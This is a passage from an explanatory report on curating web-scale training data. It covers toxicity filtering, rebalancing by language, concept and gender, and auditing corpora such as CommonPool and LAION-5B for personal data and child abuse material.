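*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes small language models trained on a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing all of those sentences significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly lowered their performance. The paper also includes a comparison that Longpre and colleagues' experiment lacked, in which the same number of harmless sentences was removed instead. This lowered performance by a similar amount but did not reduce bias as much. In this experiment, the drop in performance therefore came from having less text, while much of the drop in bias came from removing the toxic text.

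The result is compatible with that of Li, Chen and colleagues because the small models received no later correction and were tested for bias, not toxic output. A developer who plans to release a model without further training has good reason to remove abusive text, but one who plans to steer the model may have reason to keep some.

A developer can also keep a document but reduce what the model learns from its worst parts. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates how much each token in the training data contributes to toxic behaviour and suppresses the effect of the harmful ones during training. This made models up to ten times less toxic than untreated ones and up to three times less toxic than models corrected later by standard methods. Because the method works on individual tokens, a long article containing one slur could keep most of its influence. But the method relies on someone's definition of toxicity,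 so it could suppress a dialect's vocabulary as easily as a word list could.

Toxic text can also be rewritten instead of removed. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) reports an experiment in which a language model rewrote pairs of messages from 100,000 4chan discussions to remove the abuse and keep any useful facts. The rewritten text scored as less toxic than conversations the model invented from scratch. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) also found that rewriting made both the dataset and the models trained on it less toxic, while largely preserving the text's meaning.

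Rewriting helped less in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. It slightly improved performance, but bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting model brought its own style and biases into the corpus. Rewriting might also turn a post in African American Language into mainstream English. The corpus would keep the post's subject but lose another example of how its author writes.

### Testing a filter before using it

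Before the main training run, a team can learn most of what it needs to know about a filter by logging what the filter removes, reading some of the removed text, and comparing models trained with and without that text.

The log should count each group's documents before and after every filter:

removal rate for group g = g's documents removed ÷ g's documents before the filter

Filters usually run one after another, and each one processes only the text that earlier filters kept. The team should therefore also run each filter alone on the same random sample of the crawl. The team should count text about a group separately from text that seems to be by members of the group, since a filter may treat them differently. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a word list also publish how often it flags text about different groups.

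A high removal rate doesn't prove that a filter is unfair, because some groups attract more abuse or more spam. People have to read some of what it removed. The share of a group's documents that the filter removes by mistake is

mistaken loss = removal rate × share of removed documents that readers would keep

The Shutterstock list removed 37% of the C4 documents labelled African American Language. If readers would keep half of the removed documents, the list wrongly removed 19% of all the documents with that label. If they would keep a tenth, that figure is under 4%, and most of the removal was justified. A random sample of 400 removed documents per group is enough to estimate the share readers would keep to within about five percentage points, and a sample of 100 to within about ten.

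The readers should include members of the groups concerned, and the team should record their disagreements. They should also check whether each document belongs to the group, because the classifier for African American Language was often wrong. A second sample, from the documents the filter kept, will show how much abuse it missed.

The last step is to train several models that differ only in their data. All the datasets should come from the same crawl.

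| Training data | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | The starting point |
| Filtered text | The filter's total effect |
| Unfiltered text minus as much text chosen at random | The effect of having less text |
| Filtered text plus the removed documents that readers would keep | The effect of the filter's mistakes |

Readers can't check every removed document, so for the last dataset the team will need to train a classifier on the readers' decisions or restore whole categories that the readers mostly wanted to keep. The team should train each model more than once, because small differences may be due to chance. The models should also go through the same later training as the finished product, since Li, Chen and colleagues found that later training can change which data produces the less toxic model.

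The tests should cover the model's accuracy for each group, its ability to recognise abuse, and the abuse it produces. The team should have people judge that abuse, preferably members of the groups it targets, rather than rely on the filter. If restoring the documents improves results for a group without making the model more abusive, the team should change the filter. If the model becomes more abusive, the team can try a different threshold or give individual tokens less weight before leaving out the group's text.

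## Rebalancing a web corpus instead of shrinking it

Even with well-tested filters, a group may supply only a tiny part of a web corpus. A team can then change how often that group's items appear in training. This is much cheaper than collecting new data, but it is limited to items already in the crawl.

### Dropping, repeating and weighting

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 post about an image generator, uses cats and dogs to show how filtering can unbalance a dataset. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of each, and a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, leaving 50 cats and 25 dogs. A team can restore the balance in three ways.

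| Method | What the team does | Different photographs left | Photographs processed per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping | Discards 25 cats at random | 50 | 50 |
| Repeating | Shows each dog twice | 75 | 100 |
| Weighting | Doubles the loss on each dog | 75 | 75 |

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, so doubling the loss on a photograph has roughly the same effect as showing the model that photograph twice, but takes less computation.

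The cost of the first two methods depends on the group's present share of the data, p, and its target share, q:

share of the corpus left after dropping = p ÷ q

increase in how often the model sees each of the group's items = q ÷ p

The second formula assumes that the length of training stays the same. To raise a language from 0.001% to 1% of the corpus, a team could discard 99.9% of the corpus, all of it in other languages, or show the model each item in that language about 1,000 times as often. Giving each item a weight of 1,000 would avoid the extra passes, but a single odd caption could change the model as much as a thousand ordinary ones.

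Repetition also encourages memorisation. OpenAI gave an early model 50,000 captions from its training data, and the model reproduced the training image in a few hundred cases. All of those images had near-copies in the dataset. After OpenAI removed near-copies, which made up almost a quarter of the data, the same test found no reproduced images. Repeating a small group's photographs hundreds of times to train an image generator could therefore expose the people in them to a privacy risk that others don't face.

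### Raising seven languages to 1% each

Wang and colleagues repeated examples in seven languages, which together made up 0.8% of their web data, until each language made up 1% of training. They drew the other 93% from the original data and did not make training longer. The table shows the middle-sized model's accuracy at matching pictures and captions, in per cent.

| Dataset | Seven rare languages, before | After | Other languages, before | After |
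|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion pairs | 12.3 | 21.2 | 44.5 | 43.8 |
| 10 billion | 22.9 | 28.0 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| 100 billion | 25.0 | 29.9 | 54.6 | 54.3 |

Accuracy in the rare languages rose by five to nine points, while the other languages lost less than one. A model trained on the rebalanced dataset of 10 billion pairs also did better on the rare languages than one trained on the original 100 billion. So showing the model existing captions more often helped these languages more than gathering ten times as many pairs, although doing both helped most.

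The gains varied widely between languages. The next table gives the results for the largest dataset when the model had to find the right picture for a caption.

| Language | Original share | Increase in share | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Māori | 0.001% | 1,000 times | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Telugu | 0.036% | 28 times | 17.0% | 19.9% |
| Swahili | 0.046% | 22 times | 10.4% | 21.8% |
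| Filipino | 0.111% | 9 times | 16.3% | 25.1% |
| Bengali | 0.113% | 9 times | 22.7% | 26.7% |
| Hebrew | 0.240% | 4 times | 45.9% | 48.4% |
| Hindi | 0.267% | 4 times | 20.0% | 20.8% |

Swahili accuracy doubled, but Māori stayed below 4% despite by far the largest increase in data. The rebalanced 10-billion dataset, with about a tenth as many Māori pairs, did almost as well on Māori (3.7%). One possible reason is that the team relied on the language declared in each page's code, so some "Māori" pages may be in another language.

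Wang and colleagues also report that rebalancing improved cultural diversity. With the largest dataset, average accuracy on six cultural tests rose by 0.7 points, but the whole gain came from one test, in which the model guesses the country where a household object was photographed. Accuracy at recognising objects photographed in Africa fell by 0.9 points, despite more captions in Swahili. Average accuracy on the Western tests fell by 0.7 points, and more than half of that drop came from the test on tissue samples. Differences this small could be due to chance.

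### Capping common concepts

Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, used dropping instead, and balanced concepts within each language. They made a list of concepts for each language from Wikipedia and WordNet, a database of word meanings, and counted how many captions mentioned each one. The chance of keeping a caption because it mentions a given concept is

chance = 1 if the count is below t, and t ÷ count otherwise

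where t is a threshold. An earlier English-only version set t at 170,000, so a concept with 17 million captions had a chance of 1%. A caption gets a separate chance for each concept it mentions. A picture of a dog at a little-known shrine will therefore stay in the dataset because of the shrine, however many dogs there are.

The English threshold is too high for a language with few captions, because even its common concepts would fall below the threshold and crowd out the rare ones. The team therefore set each language's threshold so that rare concepts supplied about 6% of matches in every language. In a test with a small model, this raised ImageNet accuracy to 64.7%, from 61.1% with the English threshold everywhere. Results in other languages barely changed. A model trained only on English still scored higher on ImageNet, at 67.5%.

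English made up 44% of the new dataset, so training for the usual length would include less than half as much English as before. Chuang and colleagues trained 2.3 times as long to compensate. The table gives results for their largest model.

| Training data | Pairs processed | ImageNet | Matching captions in 36 languages | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 13 billion | 80.4% | Not tested | 52.8% |
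| All except English | 17 billion | 71.4% | 59.9% | 68.6% |
| All languages | 13 billion | 79.5% | 62.6% | 65.8% |
| All languages | 29 billion | 81.3% | 64.3% | 69.0% |

With the same amount of training, the model trained on all languages scored 0.9 points lower on ImageNet than the English-only model and 13 points higher on landmarks. With longer training, it scored higher on both. Chuang and colleagues conclude that training on English and other languages together can improve results for both, but they did not train the English-only model for longer, which might have improved it too. At the next smaller model size, including all languages still lowered the ImageNet score by 0.7 points after longer training.

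There is better evidence that English captions help with other languages. The model trained on all languages matched captions in 36 languages better than the model trained without English, even though it processed fewer pairs. But it did worse on a version of ImageNet translated into 280 languages.

This method doesn't require anyone to label the people in the pictures. But it leaves stereotypes in place, because it drops captions mentioning nurses without regard to who is shown. If 90% of the nurses are women before the cap, about 90% will be women afterwards.

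### Undoing the side effects of a filter

OpenAI used weighting to correct a gender bias that its own filters had added. Before training DALL·E 2, it removed violent and sexual images with classifiers set to catch nearly all of them, even though this also removed many harmless pictures. In a test with an earlier generator, the model trained on unfiltered data produced more images of men than women for the prompt "a ceo", while the one trained on filtered data produced almost only men.

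The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that "woman" fell further because the web may show women in sexual contexts more often than men, and because the classifiers may have been biased.

To correct this, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and gave each remaining picture the weight

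weight = probability of unfiltered ÷ probability of filtered

In the cats-and-dogs example, dogs are half of the unfiltered photographs and a third of the filtered ones, so each dog photograph gets a weight of (1/2) ÷ (1/3) = 1.5. Each cat photograph gets a weight of 0.75, half as much. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier simple, because a more powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad kinds of picture the filter tended to remove.

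With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" came within 1% of their original values. When OpenAI trained the filtered model further with the weights, its pictures also became much more like those of the unfiltered model. The method required no gender labels. But it aimed only to restore the original mix, in which "a ceo" already meant a man more often than a woman. Weighting also can't bring back a kind of picture that the filter has removed completely.

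OpenAI later dealt with the remaining imbalance outside the training data. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a change to how the system handles prompts that ask for a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

### Balancing groups and their associations

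Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried to correct the original mix as well. They used software to infer perceived gender and occupation from each picture and caption. Their algorithm then gave every item a weight q between 0 and 1, its chance of staying in the dataset. It chose the weights to bring two averages close to zero for every group and trait:

average of q × (s − π)

average of q × (s − π) × y

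Here s is 1 if the item shows the group and 0 if it doesn't, π is the group's target share, and y is 1 if the item shows the trait. The first average controls the group's share of the dataset, and the second controls its share of the items with that trait.

A dataset might contain pictures of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, where 60 of the women and 10 of the men are secretaries. If a team drops 50 of the women who are secretaries and 50 of the men who aren't, it loses 5% of its pictures and keeps 950 women and 950 men, with 10 secretaries in each group. In the actual experiments, the algorithm dropped about 10% of the data, the least that would satisfy all the conditions.

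The researchers trained more than 150 models, most of them small, on a billion examples each. Balancing the data reduced both representation bias and association bias. Representation bias depended mostly on the data the model saw last, so balancing only the final tenth of training had a large effect. Association bias depended on how much of the training used balanced data, regardless of when. A team that wants to weaken stereotypes about occupations therefore has to balance the data from the start.

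A model can also learn stereotypes indirectly. Even if the data shows equal numbers of female and male pilots, a model may link pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery, which appears with men elsewhere in the data. The team asked a language model to suggest such proxies, including "computer" and "briefcase", and balanced those as well. Compared with balancing without proxies, this further reduced representation bias but increased association bias, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

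After balancing, the models classified images better but were worse at matching pictures with captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced both effects to the loss of pictures of people. Few pictures in ImageNet show people, but more than 40% of those in MS-COCO, one of the matching tests, do. The models could still tell women from men about as well as before.

The team then tested balancing on data that had already passed a quality filter, using SigLIP, a newer model similar to CLIP. They showed the model one man and one woman and asked which had a given occupation. The table includes the largest gap for any occupation between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

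| Measure | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Largest occupation gap, FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| Largest occupation gap, everyday scenes | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Right MS-COCO caption among the top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |

This time balancing did not reduce accuracy on any reported test. With a gap of 29.9 points, the model still chose one gender about 65% of the time for the worst occupation. The team concluded that balancing helps but is not enough on its own.

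Google DeepMind has since used the method in a released model. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that representation bias fell from 35.5% in the old SigLIP to 7.3% in a new model of the same size. The old model matched about 85% of random pictures more closely to "men" than to "women", compared with about 57% for the new one. Several of the researchers had also worked on the balancing algorithm. The training method and the mix of languages also changed, so balancing may not account for the whole improvement. The gaps between income groups and between world regions narrowed little or not at all.

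### Labels that people may not want

Methods that balance gender or race need labels for millions of people. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) produced such labels in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. Their software found about 200 million people in the dataset. Three existing models labelled a sample by perceived gender and race or ethnicity. Where the models agreed, the team used their labels to train classifiers, which then labelled everyone else.

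The annotations give some support to balancing. How often women and men appeared with particular words in the data predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in models trained on it. This is a correlation, but it fits what Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found when they changed the data.

The labels are less reliable for race than for gender. On 648 pictures, two people's judgments of race or ethnicity had an agreement score of 0.654, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The classifier's agreement with people was almost as high, at 0.638. A better classifier would not solve this problem, because people disagree about a stranger's race or ethnicity. The classifier never confused women with men in this sample, but it sometimes guessed a hidden person's gender from clothing.

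Classification errors matter most for rare groups. Suppose a group makes up 1% of a corpus, and a classifier finds 90% of the group's items but also wrongly assigns 2% of all other items to the group. Only 31% of the items it assigns to the group will belong there. If a team repeats those items until they make up 10% of training, the group's true share will rise only to about 3%, and most of the repeated items will show other people.

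Labelling people can be unlawful or unwelcome even when the labels are accurate. European data protection law restricts the processing of data that reveals racial or ethnic origin. The people in a web crawl never agreed to be labelled, and some would object to the labelling or the categories used. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that assigning identities can be ethically fraught, and they consider access to the labels only on request. A team can reduce the risk by deleting the labels after calculating the weights, but it still has to classify people first. Balancing by language or concept avoids classifying people.

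### What balancing leaves alone

A balancing algorithm works only on the groups and traits listed for it. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues listed women and men, so their method gave no protection to people who are neither. A longer list is harder to satisfy because the algorithm must meet m × (c + 1) conditions for m groups and c traits. Two groups and 20 occupations produce 42 conditions, while 20 groups and 100 traits produce 2,020.

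Biases outside the list can persist or get stronger. Al Sahili et al. (2025) found that SigLIP 2 had weaker stereotypes about who is assertive and who is caring, but kept the associations with crime that models learn from English data. In Xhosa, a southern African language with few captions, those associations became stronger.

Rebalancing doesn't remove insults either. If captions call one group criminals more often than another, an algorithm can equalise the rates and still leave thousands of insulting captions about both. Repetition can make the problem worse, because a team that shows a model Māori captions 1,000 times as often also repeats every slur and mistranslation in them just as often.

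But when a group is rare enough to need this much repetition, people may be able to check all of its items. The largest dataset Wang and colleagues used had about a million Māori pairs. At one second each, a person could look at them all in about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. Judging the captions would take longer and require people who read Māori, but several readers could share the work. They could remove insults and pages in the wrong language before the team repeats the rest.

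### Choosing a method

Dropping examples works best when a team has more data than it can train on and the overrepresented groups or concepts are very common. It shortens training and doesn't increase memorisation. It is a poor way to raise the share of a very rare group, because it would discard nearly all the other data.

Repeating is better when a group has few but useful items, especially if the team can identify them by language or source. Small increases are fairly safe. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues cite evidence that a model learns about as much from seeing an item a second time as from seeing a new one, as long as the model still has more to learn. If a group's items would need hundreds of repetitions, the team should spend its money on checking them and collecting more.

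Weighting suits small corrections, like those OpenAI made after filtering, where a team wants to keep every item without lengthening training. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues chose to drop items instead, partly because earlier studies had found that this tends to work better. In theory, a large enough model can fit every training item perfectly whatever the weights, although this matters less when it trains on each of billions of items only a few times.

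Some teams instead give extra weight to whichever group the model serves worst. Alloula and colleagues warn that this sometimes fails. They also cite two studies in which a model's accuracy on medical images of women stayed the same or sometimes fell as women's share of the training data rose. Before rebalancing the whole corpus, a team could test several shares for a group in a short trial to see whether that group benefits.

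## Auditing a dataset that nobody can read

A team can filter or rebalance a web corpus sensibly only if it knows roughly what the corpus contains. Looking at every pair in CommonPool for one second would take a person about 400 years, so auditors read a random sample, use software to search for particular kinds of items, or do both. A small sample gives good estimates of common content, but it can easily miss rare content, which includes some of the most harmful items.

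### What a random sample can find

The accuracy of a random sample depends on how many items the auditors draw, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. If a share p of the n sampled items are of some kind, the 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A random sample of 10,000 items gives a margin of error of at most one percentage point, whether the dataset has a million items or 100 billion. One person spending a minute on each item could review the sample in about a month of full-time work.

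Rare items are much harder to find. If a kind of item has frequency p, the chance that n draws all miss it is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

so auditors need about 3 ÷ p draws to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one.

| Frequency | Draws needed | Time at one second each, without stopping | Number in a dataset of 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 minutes | 50 million |
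| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours | 500,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 35 days | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 347 days | 500 |

The same rule limits what auditors can conclude when they find nothing. If there are no passports among 10,000 random items, they can be 95% confident only that passports make up less than 0.03% of the dataset. In CommonPool, that would still allow for 3.8 million passports.

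Software can check every item, but when the target is rare, most of the items it flags will be false alarms. Suppose a dataset of 5 billion items contains 500 targets, and a program finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other items. It will flag 450 targets and about 50,000 harmless items, so fewer than 1% of the flagged items are targets. The program is still useful because people can check 50,000 items. But the auditors won't know about the 50 targets it missed, and they would need about 300 million random draws from the unflagged items to have a good chance of finding one.

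### Résumés and faces in CommonPool

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, 2025) looked for personal information in CommonPool by combining sampling, software and reading. In April 2025 they downloaded the smallest official version of the dataset, a random 0.1% containing 12.8 million image-caption pairs. One program extracted the text visible in each image. Another, Microsoft's Presidio, searched this text and the captions for names, addresses and identity numbers. Presidio made many mistakes, such as labelling random strings of digits as bank account numbers, so the researchers checked hits by eye before counting them.

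Their search for résumés shows how quickly the numbers fall.

| Step | Images left |
|---|---|
| Text in the image includes "resume", "cv" or a similar term | 3,770 |
| Image still available to download | 3,634 |
| Legible résumé or cover letter, not obviously fake | 805 |
| Matches a real person with a public online presence | 168 |

In the last step, at least three details, such as a job title, city or graduation year, had to match a LinkedIn profile or another public source. Since the sample was a thousandth of the dataset, 168 résumés suggest about 168,000 in the full dataset. The 95% interval runs from 136,000 to 200,000, and Hong and colleagues report the lower end, "at least 136,000".

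The interval accounts only for sampling error. The published figure is a conservative minimum because the search used only English terms, the software couldn't read every image, and the count excluded people without a public profile. If all 805 legible résumés were genuine, the total would be about 805,000. Most of the 168 résumés included contact details, and some disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

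The researchers also found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences and passports, including a child's. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition. These cases prove that such material is in the dataset but don't show how much of it there is.

CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by blurring faces. To test this, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition found a face where the dataset's own detector had found none. The researchers looked at these images and found that 854 showed real people, 357 showed drawings and 234 showed no face at all. At that rate, the whole dataset would contain about 109 million such images of real people, with an interval of 100 million to 119 million.

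This is also a minimum, because Rekognition misses faces too and the count leaves out images in which the dataset's detector found only some of the faces. But most of the unblurred faces covered less than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, so many would be hard to recognise. A name appeared in the caption or picture in 52 of the 854 images. At that rate, roughly 7 million images in CommonPool combine an unblurred face with a name, though not always the name of the person shown.

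### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Hong and colleagues could look at the images their software flagged. Auditors searching for child sexual abuse material usually can't, because most US institutions may not legally view it, even to verify it, according to a report reposted by the AI Incident Database. Instead, they calculate a short code called a hash from each file and compare it with child-protection organisations' lists of hashes from previously identified images. A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy of the file, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can still match after someone resizes the picture.

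Thiel (2023), a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, used both kinds of hash to examine LAION-5B in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.) He told Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that the work began in about September 2023. He published it that December.

Hash matching found hundreds of known abuse images. To find others, Thiel looked for pictures with similar embeddings and ran classifiers. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that 27 PhotoDNA matches in one segment of the dataset led to 2,773 neighbouring results. Outside organisations then verified many new candidates. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the researchers did not view the abuse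 images and that some of the images came from mainstream social media sites.

Gizmodo reported 3,226 suspected images. Of these, 1,008 had links that still worked and led to confirmed or likely abuse material, about one in every 5.8 million pairs in LAION-5B. A random sample as large as the one from CommonPool would have contained about two of them, and no ordinary reader could have gone through the whole sample. Only a search for this kind of image was likely to find them.

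LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) reports checking the dataset against 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and 3,114 from Thiel. It removed the 2,236 matching links without opening them. LAION calls this number an upper limit on links to known abuse material, since many of the links were probably dead, and says that higher estimates are therefore wrong.

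LAION's own counts show why the true number could be higher. The two organisations' lists produced at most 1,147 of the matches, so at least 1,089 came only from Thiel's much shorter list. This is probably because LAION compared cryptographic hashes, which miss altered copies, while Thiel had also used perceptual hashes, neighbour searches and classifiers. Even his methods rely on known material or on what a classifier can be trained to recognise, so a new photograph unlike any known one could pass every check. The cleaned dataset contains none of the abuse images on these lists, as LAION claims, but nobody can rule out that it contains others.

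Software had given most of the matched images a very high score for unsafe content, but LAION had tagged them without removing them from LAION-5B. The stricter version of Re-LAION-5B also leaves out everything that scored above 0.45, which is 176 million pairs, or about 3% of the dataset. Doing this at the start would have kept out most of the known abuse images with little loss of data, although an unsafe-content filter can remove one group's harmless pictures more often than another's.

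Cleaning the official version also doesn't clean the copies. LAION-5B consisted of links that users followed to download the images themselves, and Stanford Internet Observatory points out that no central authority hosts the images. LAION asked users to delete the old version or compare it with the new one, but couldn't make them. Cleaning the dataset also doesn't change models already trained on the images. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that Stability AI, whose image generator Stable Diffusion used parts of LAION-5B, said it had filtered the data before training.

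LAION complained that it first heard of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist, one day before publication. Security researchers usually warn an organisation privately so that it can fix a flaw before others exploit it. The same practice makes sense for datasets, provided the organisation can't use the delay to suppress the findings.

### Amazon's matches before training

A developer can also scan data before training on it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026), Amazon found hundreds of thousands of items of suspected child sexual abuse material in data gathered for its AI models and removed them before training. In 2025 it reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States.

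The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, a reprint of Bloomberg's story, gives NCMEC's totals for reports related to AI: 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025, most of them from Amazon. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set its hash matching to flag too much rather than too little, which "yields a high percentage of false positives", but didn't give the percentage. The number of reports is therefore not the number of abuse images, and its increase does not mean that such images became that much more common in training data. Comparing it with LAION's 2,236 would require knowing how much data Amazon scanned and how loosely it matched.

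Many people also misunderstood the reports. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies mark such reports by ticking a box labelled "Generative AI". Amazon sent 380,000 of the 485,000 reports marked this way in the first half of 2025, and newspapers and politicians took the total as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. According to Amazon, all of its reports came from comparing training data with known images of real victims, and none concerned AI-generated material.

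NCMEC said it could do nothing with Amazon's reports because they gave almost no information about where the material came from. It told Pfefferkorn that the reports didn't even include the file or its hash. Amazon replied that the data came from outside sources and that it didn't have those details. So the scan probably protected the models, but it did little to help investigators find victims or get the pictures taken down. If Amazon had recorded the web address of each item when it acquired the data, a match could have pointed investigators to the source.

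Google and OpenAI also scan their training data and have reported suspected abuse images, though NCMEC said companies other than Amazon sent very few reports. Anthropic said it searches its data but has not reported any such material from it. These differences could reflect cleaner data, stricter matching or less thorough searching. Outsiders can't tell which, because none of these companies has opened its data to them.

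### Documentation debt and datasheets

Amazon's missing records are an example of what Bender and colleagues called documentation debt. The sampling arithmetic only partly supports their claim that a dataset can be too large to document afterwards. A team that read random items for a month could still describe the common content of a corpus of any size well, including the main languages, subjects and kinds of website in one of 100 billion items.

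Rare content and provenance are harder to document after collection. Evidence of where an item came from disappears as websites change. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their part of CommonPool, two years after its makers had collected the images, 21.4% of the links failed. The researchers looked up the 168 confirmed résumés in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and found records for only 70. A program can easily record each item's source and date at collection, but reconstructing them later may be impossible.

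Datasheets encourage teams to write such things down early, and they work best when someone has checked the answers. Sony's team could report in its benchmark's datasheet how many images it had rejected and why, since staff had looked at each one. CommonPool's datasheet includes a warning that it is "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset", and Hong and colleagues did find such data. But a user can't learn from the warning whether to expect a hundred résumés or a hundred thousand, or how often the face blurring fails.

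A warning also does little to control what people do with the data. CommonPool's makers intended it for academic research, but they released the table of links and captions under a licence that allows commercial use. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times. A more useful datasheet for a web corpus would report how many sampled items people read, what they looked for, what they found, and the margin of error.

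### Labelling everyone in 400 million images

Software can now describe a whole web dataset in ways that once required people. Girrbach and colleagues ran a detection program on the LAION-400M images that were still online in 2022, about nine-tenths of the original, and it drew 276.8 million boxes around people. The team kept the 199.9 million boxes that were at least 30 pixels on each side, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. When a person checked 200 images, the boxes were right in 82.5% of the images. In 10%, a box surrounded something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5%, at least one person had no box.

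About 42% of the labelled boxes showed men and 35% showed women. The classifier marked race or ethnicity as "unclear" in more than half of the boxes. It labelled about 28% as white, four times the share labelled as Black, the next largest group.

The team also used the labels to compare how captions describe different groups. They found every image whose caption contained at least one of 63 crime-related words, then compared the people in those images with the people in the whole dataset.

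| Perceived group | Change in share among images with crime-related captions |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Captions for people labelled Middle Eastern were also the most often negative in tone. Excluding captions it rated neutral, the tone-scoring program rated 40% of theirs negative, compared with 33% for men and 21% for women.

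A random sample of a few thousand images could have estimated the balance of women and men almost as well as labelling every image. Full labelling is more useful when auditors combine conditions, such as a caption that mentions crime and an image that shows one recognisable group. So few images meet both conditions that a small sample would contain hardly any.

### How far the classifier's own bias matters

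False alarms don't inflate an estimate when people check every hit, as Hong and colleagues did with the résumés. Nobody can check 200 million labels, so an audit like Girrbach and colleagues' depends on the classifier making similar mistakes in all the images being compared, which equal overall accuracy for each group doesn't guarantee.

In an invented example, people from one group make up 2% of the people shown in a dataset and 2% of those in images with crime-related captions. The classifier correctly labels 90% of them in both cases. It also wrongly gives their label to 1% of other people in the whole dataset and 3% in the crime images, perhaps because it has learned to associate soldiers or ruined buildings with the group. The labels will therefore put the group at 2.8% of people overall and 4.7% in the crime images. The audit would show the group as about 70% more common in the crime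 images, although its true share is the same.

This kind of error is possible because Girrbach and colleagues found their classifier's training images for each group by searching for captions that named related countries or terms. Captions that name Middle Eastern countries often come from news about wars, so the classifier could have learned to recognize the setting as well as the face, much as the team's gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing.

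It is reassuring that the team's conclusions did not change when it kept only the race classifier's most confident predictions. In the invented example, wrong labels would have to be almost seven times as common in crime images as in ordinary ones to produce an increase of 206%, so classifier error alone seems unlikely to explain it. But a classifier can be confident and wrong for the same reason each time. A better test would have people label a few hundred crime images and a few hundred ordinary ones without seeing the captions, then compare the classifier's error rates on the two sets.

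Biased face detectors can also cause an audit to miss people. The faces that CommonPool's detector missed were smaller and darker on average than those it found, and Rekognition's age estimates were lower for them. Hong and colleagues caution that image brightness is only a rough signal, but they cite earlier research in which face and person detectors did worse on some skin tones. Faces that both detectors missed don't appear in the comparison. If both are worse at detecting people with darker skin, the audit will underestimate the number of unblurred faces and the difference between groups.

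The hate-speech classifier used to compare LAION's datasets raised similar doubts. Automatic audits are still useful, but these errors affect some conclusions more than others. One flagged image, confirmed by a person, is enough to show that a dataset contains passports. To show that a dataset treats one group worse than another, auditors also have to test the program on both groups, using the kinds of image they are comparing.

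### Search tools and the case for open data

People can also audit a dataset one search at a time. LAION offered a tool that let anyone type a description and see matching images from LAION-5B. LAION argued that people could use it to find pictures of themselves and request their removal. One person found their own medical records. When they asked how to have the images removed, a member of LAION answered that the website hosting the images was responsible, since LAION hosted none of them.

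Tracing an item to its source can show who might remove it. Hong and colleagues found that 134 of the 168 confirmed résumés came from three image-hosting addresses belonging to Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare. Some were copies, so the person who wrote the résumé could have deleted the original without affecting the version in the dataset. Asking people to find and remove their own data therefore leaves most of the work to those with the least information.

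Someone can also misuse a search tool to find pictures of a particular person and build a profile of them. CommonPool carries a similar risk because it includes the position of every face its detector found. The download program uses these positions to blur the faces, but a user can turn off the blurring and use the positions to extract the faces.

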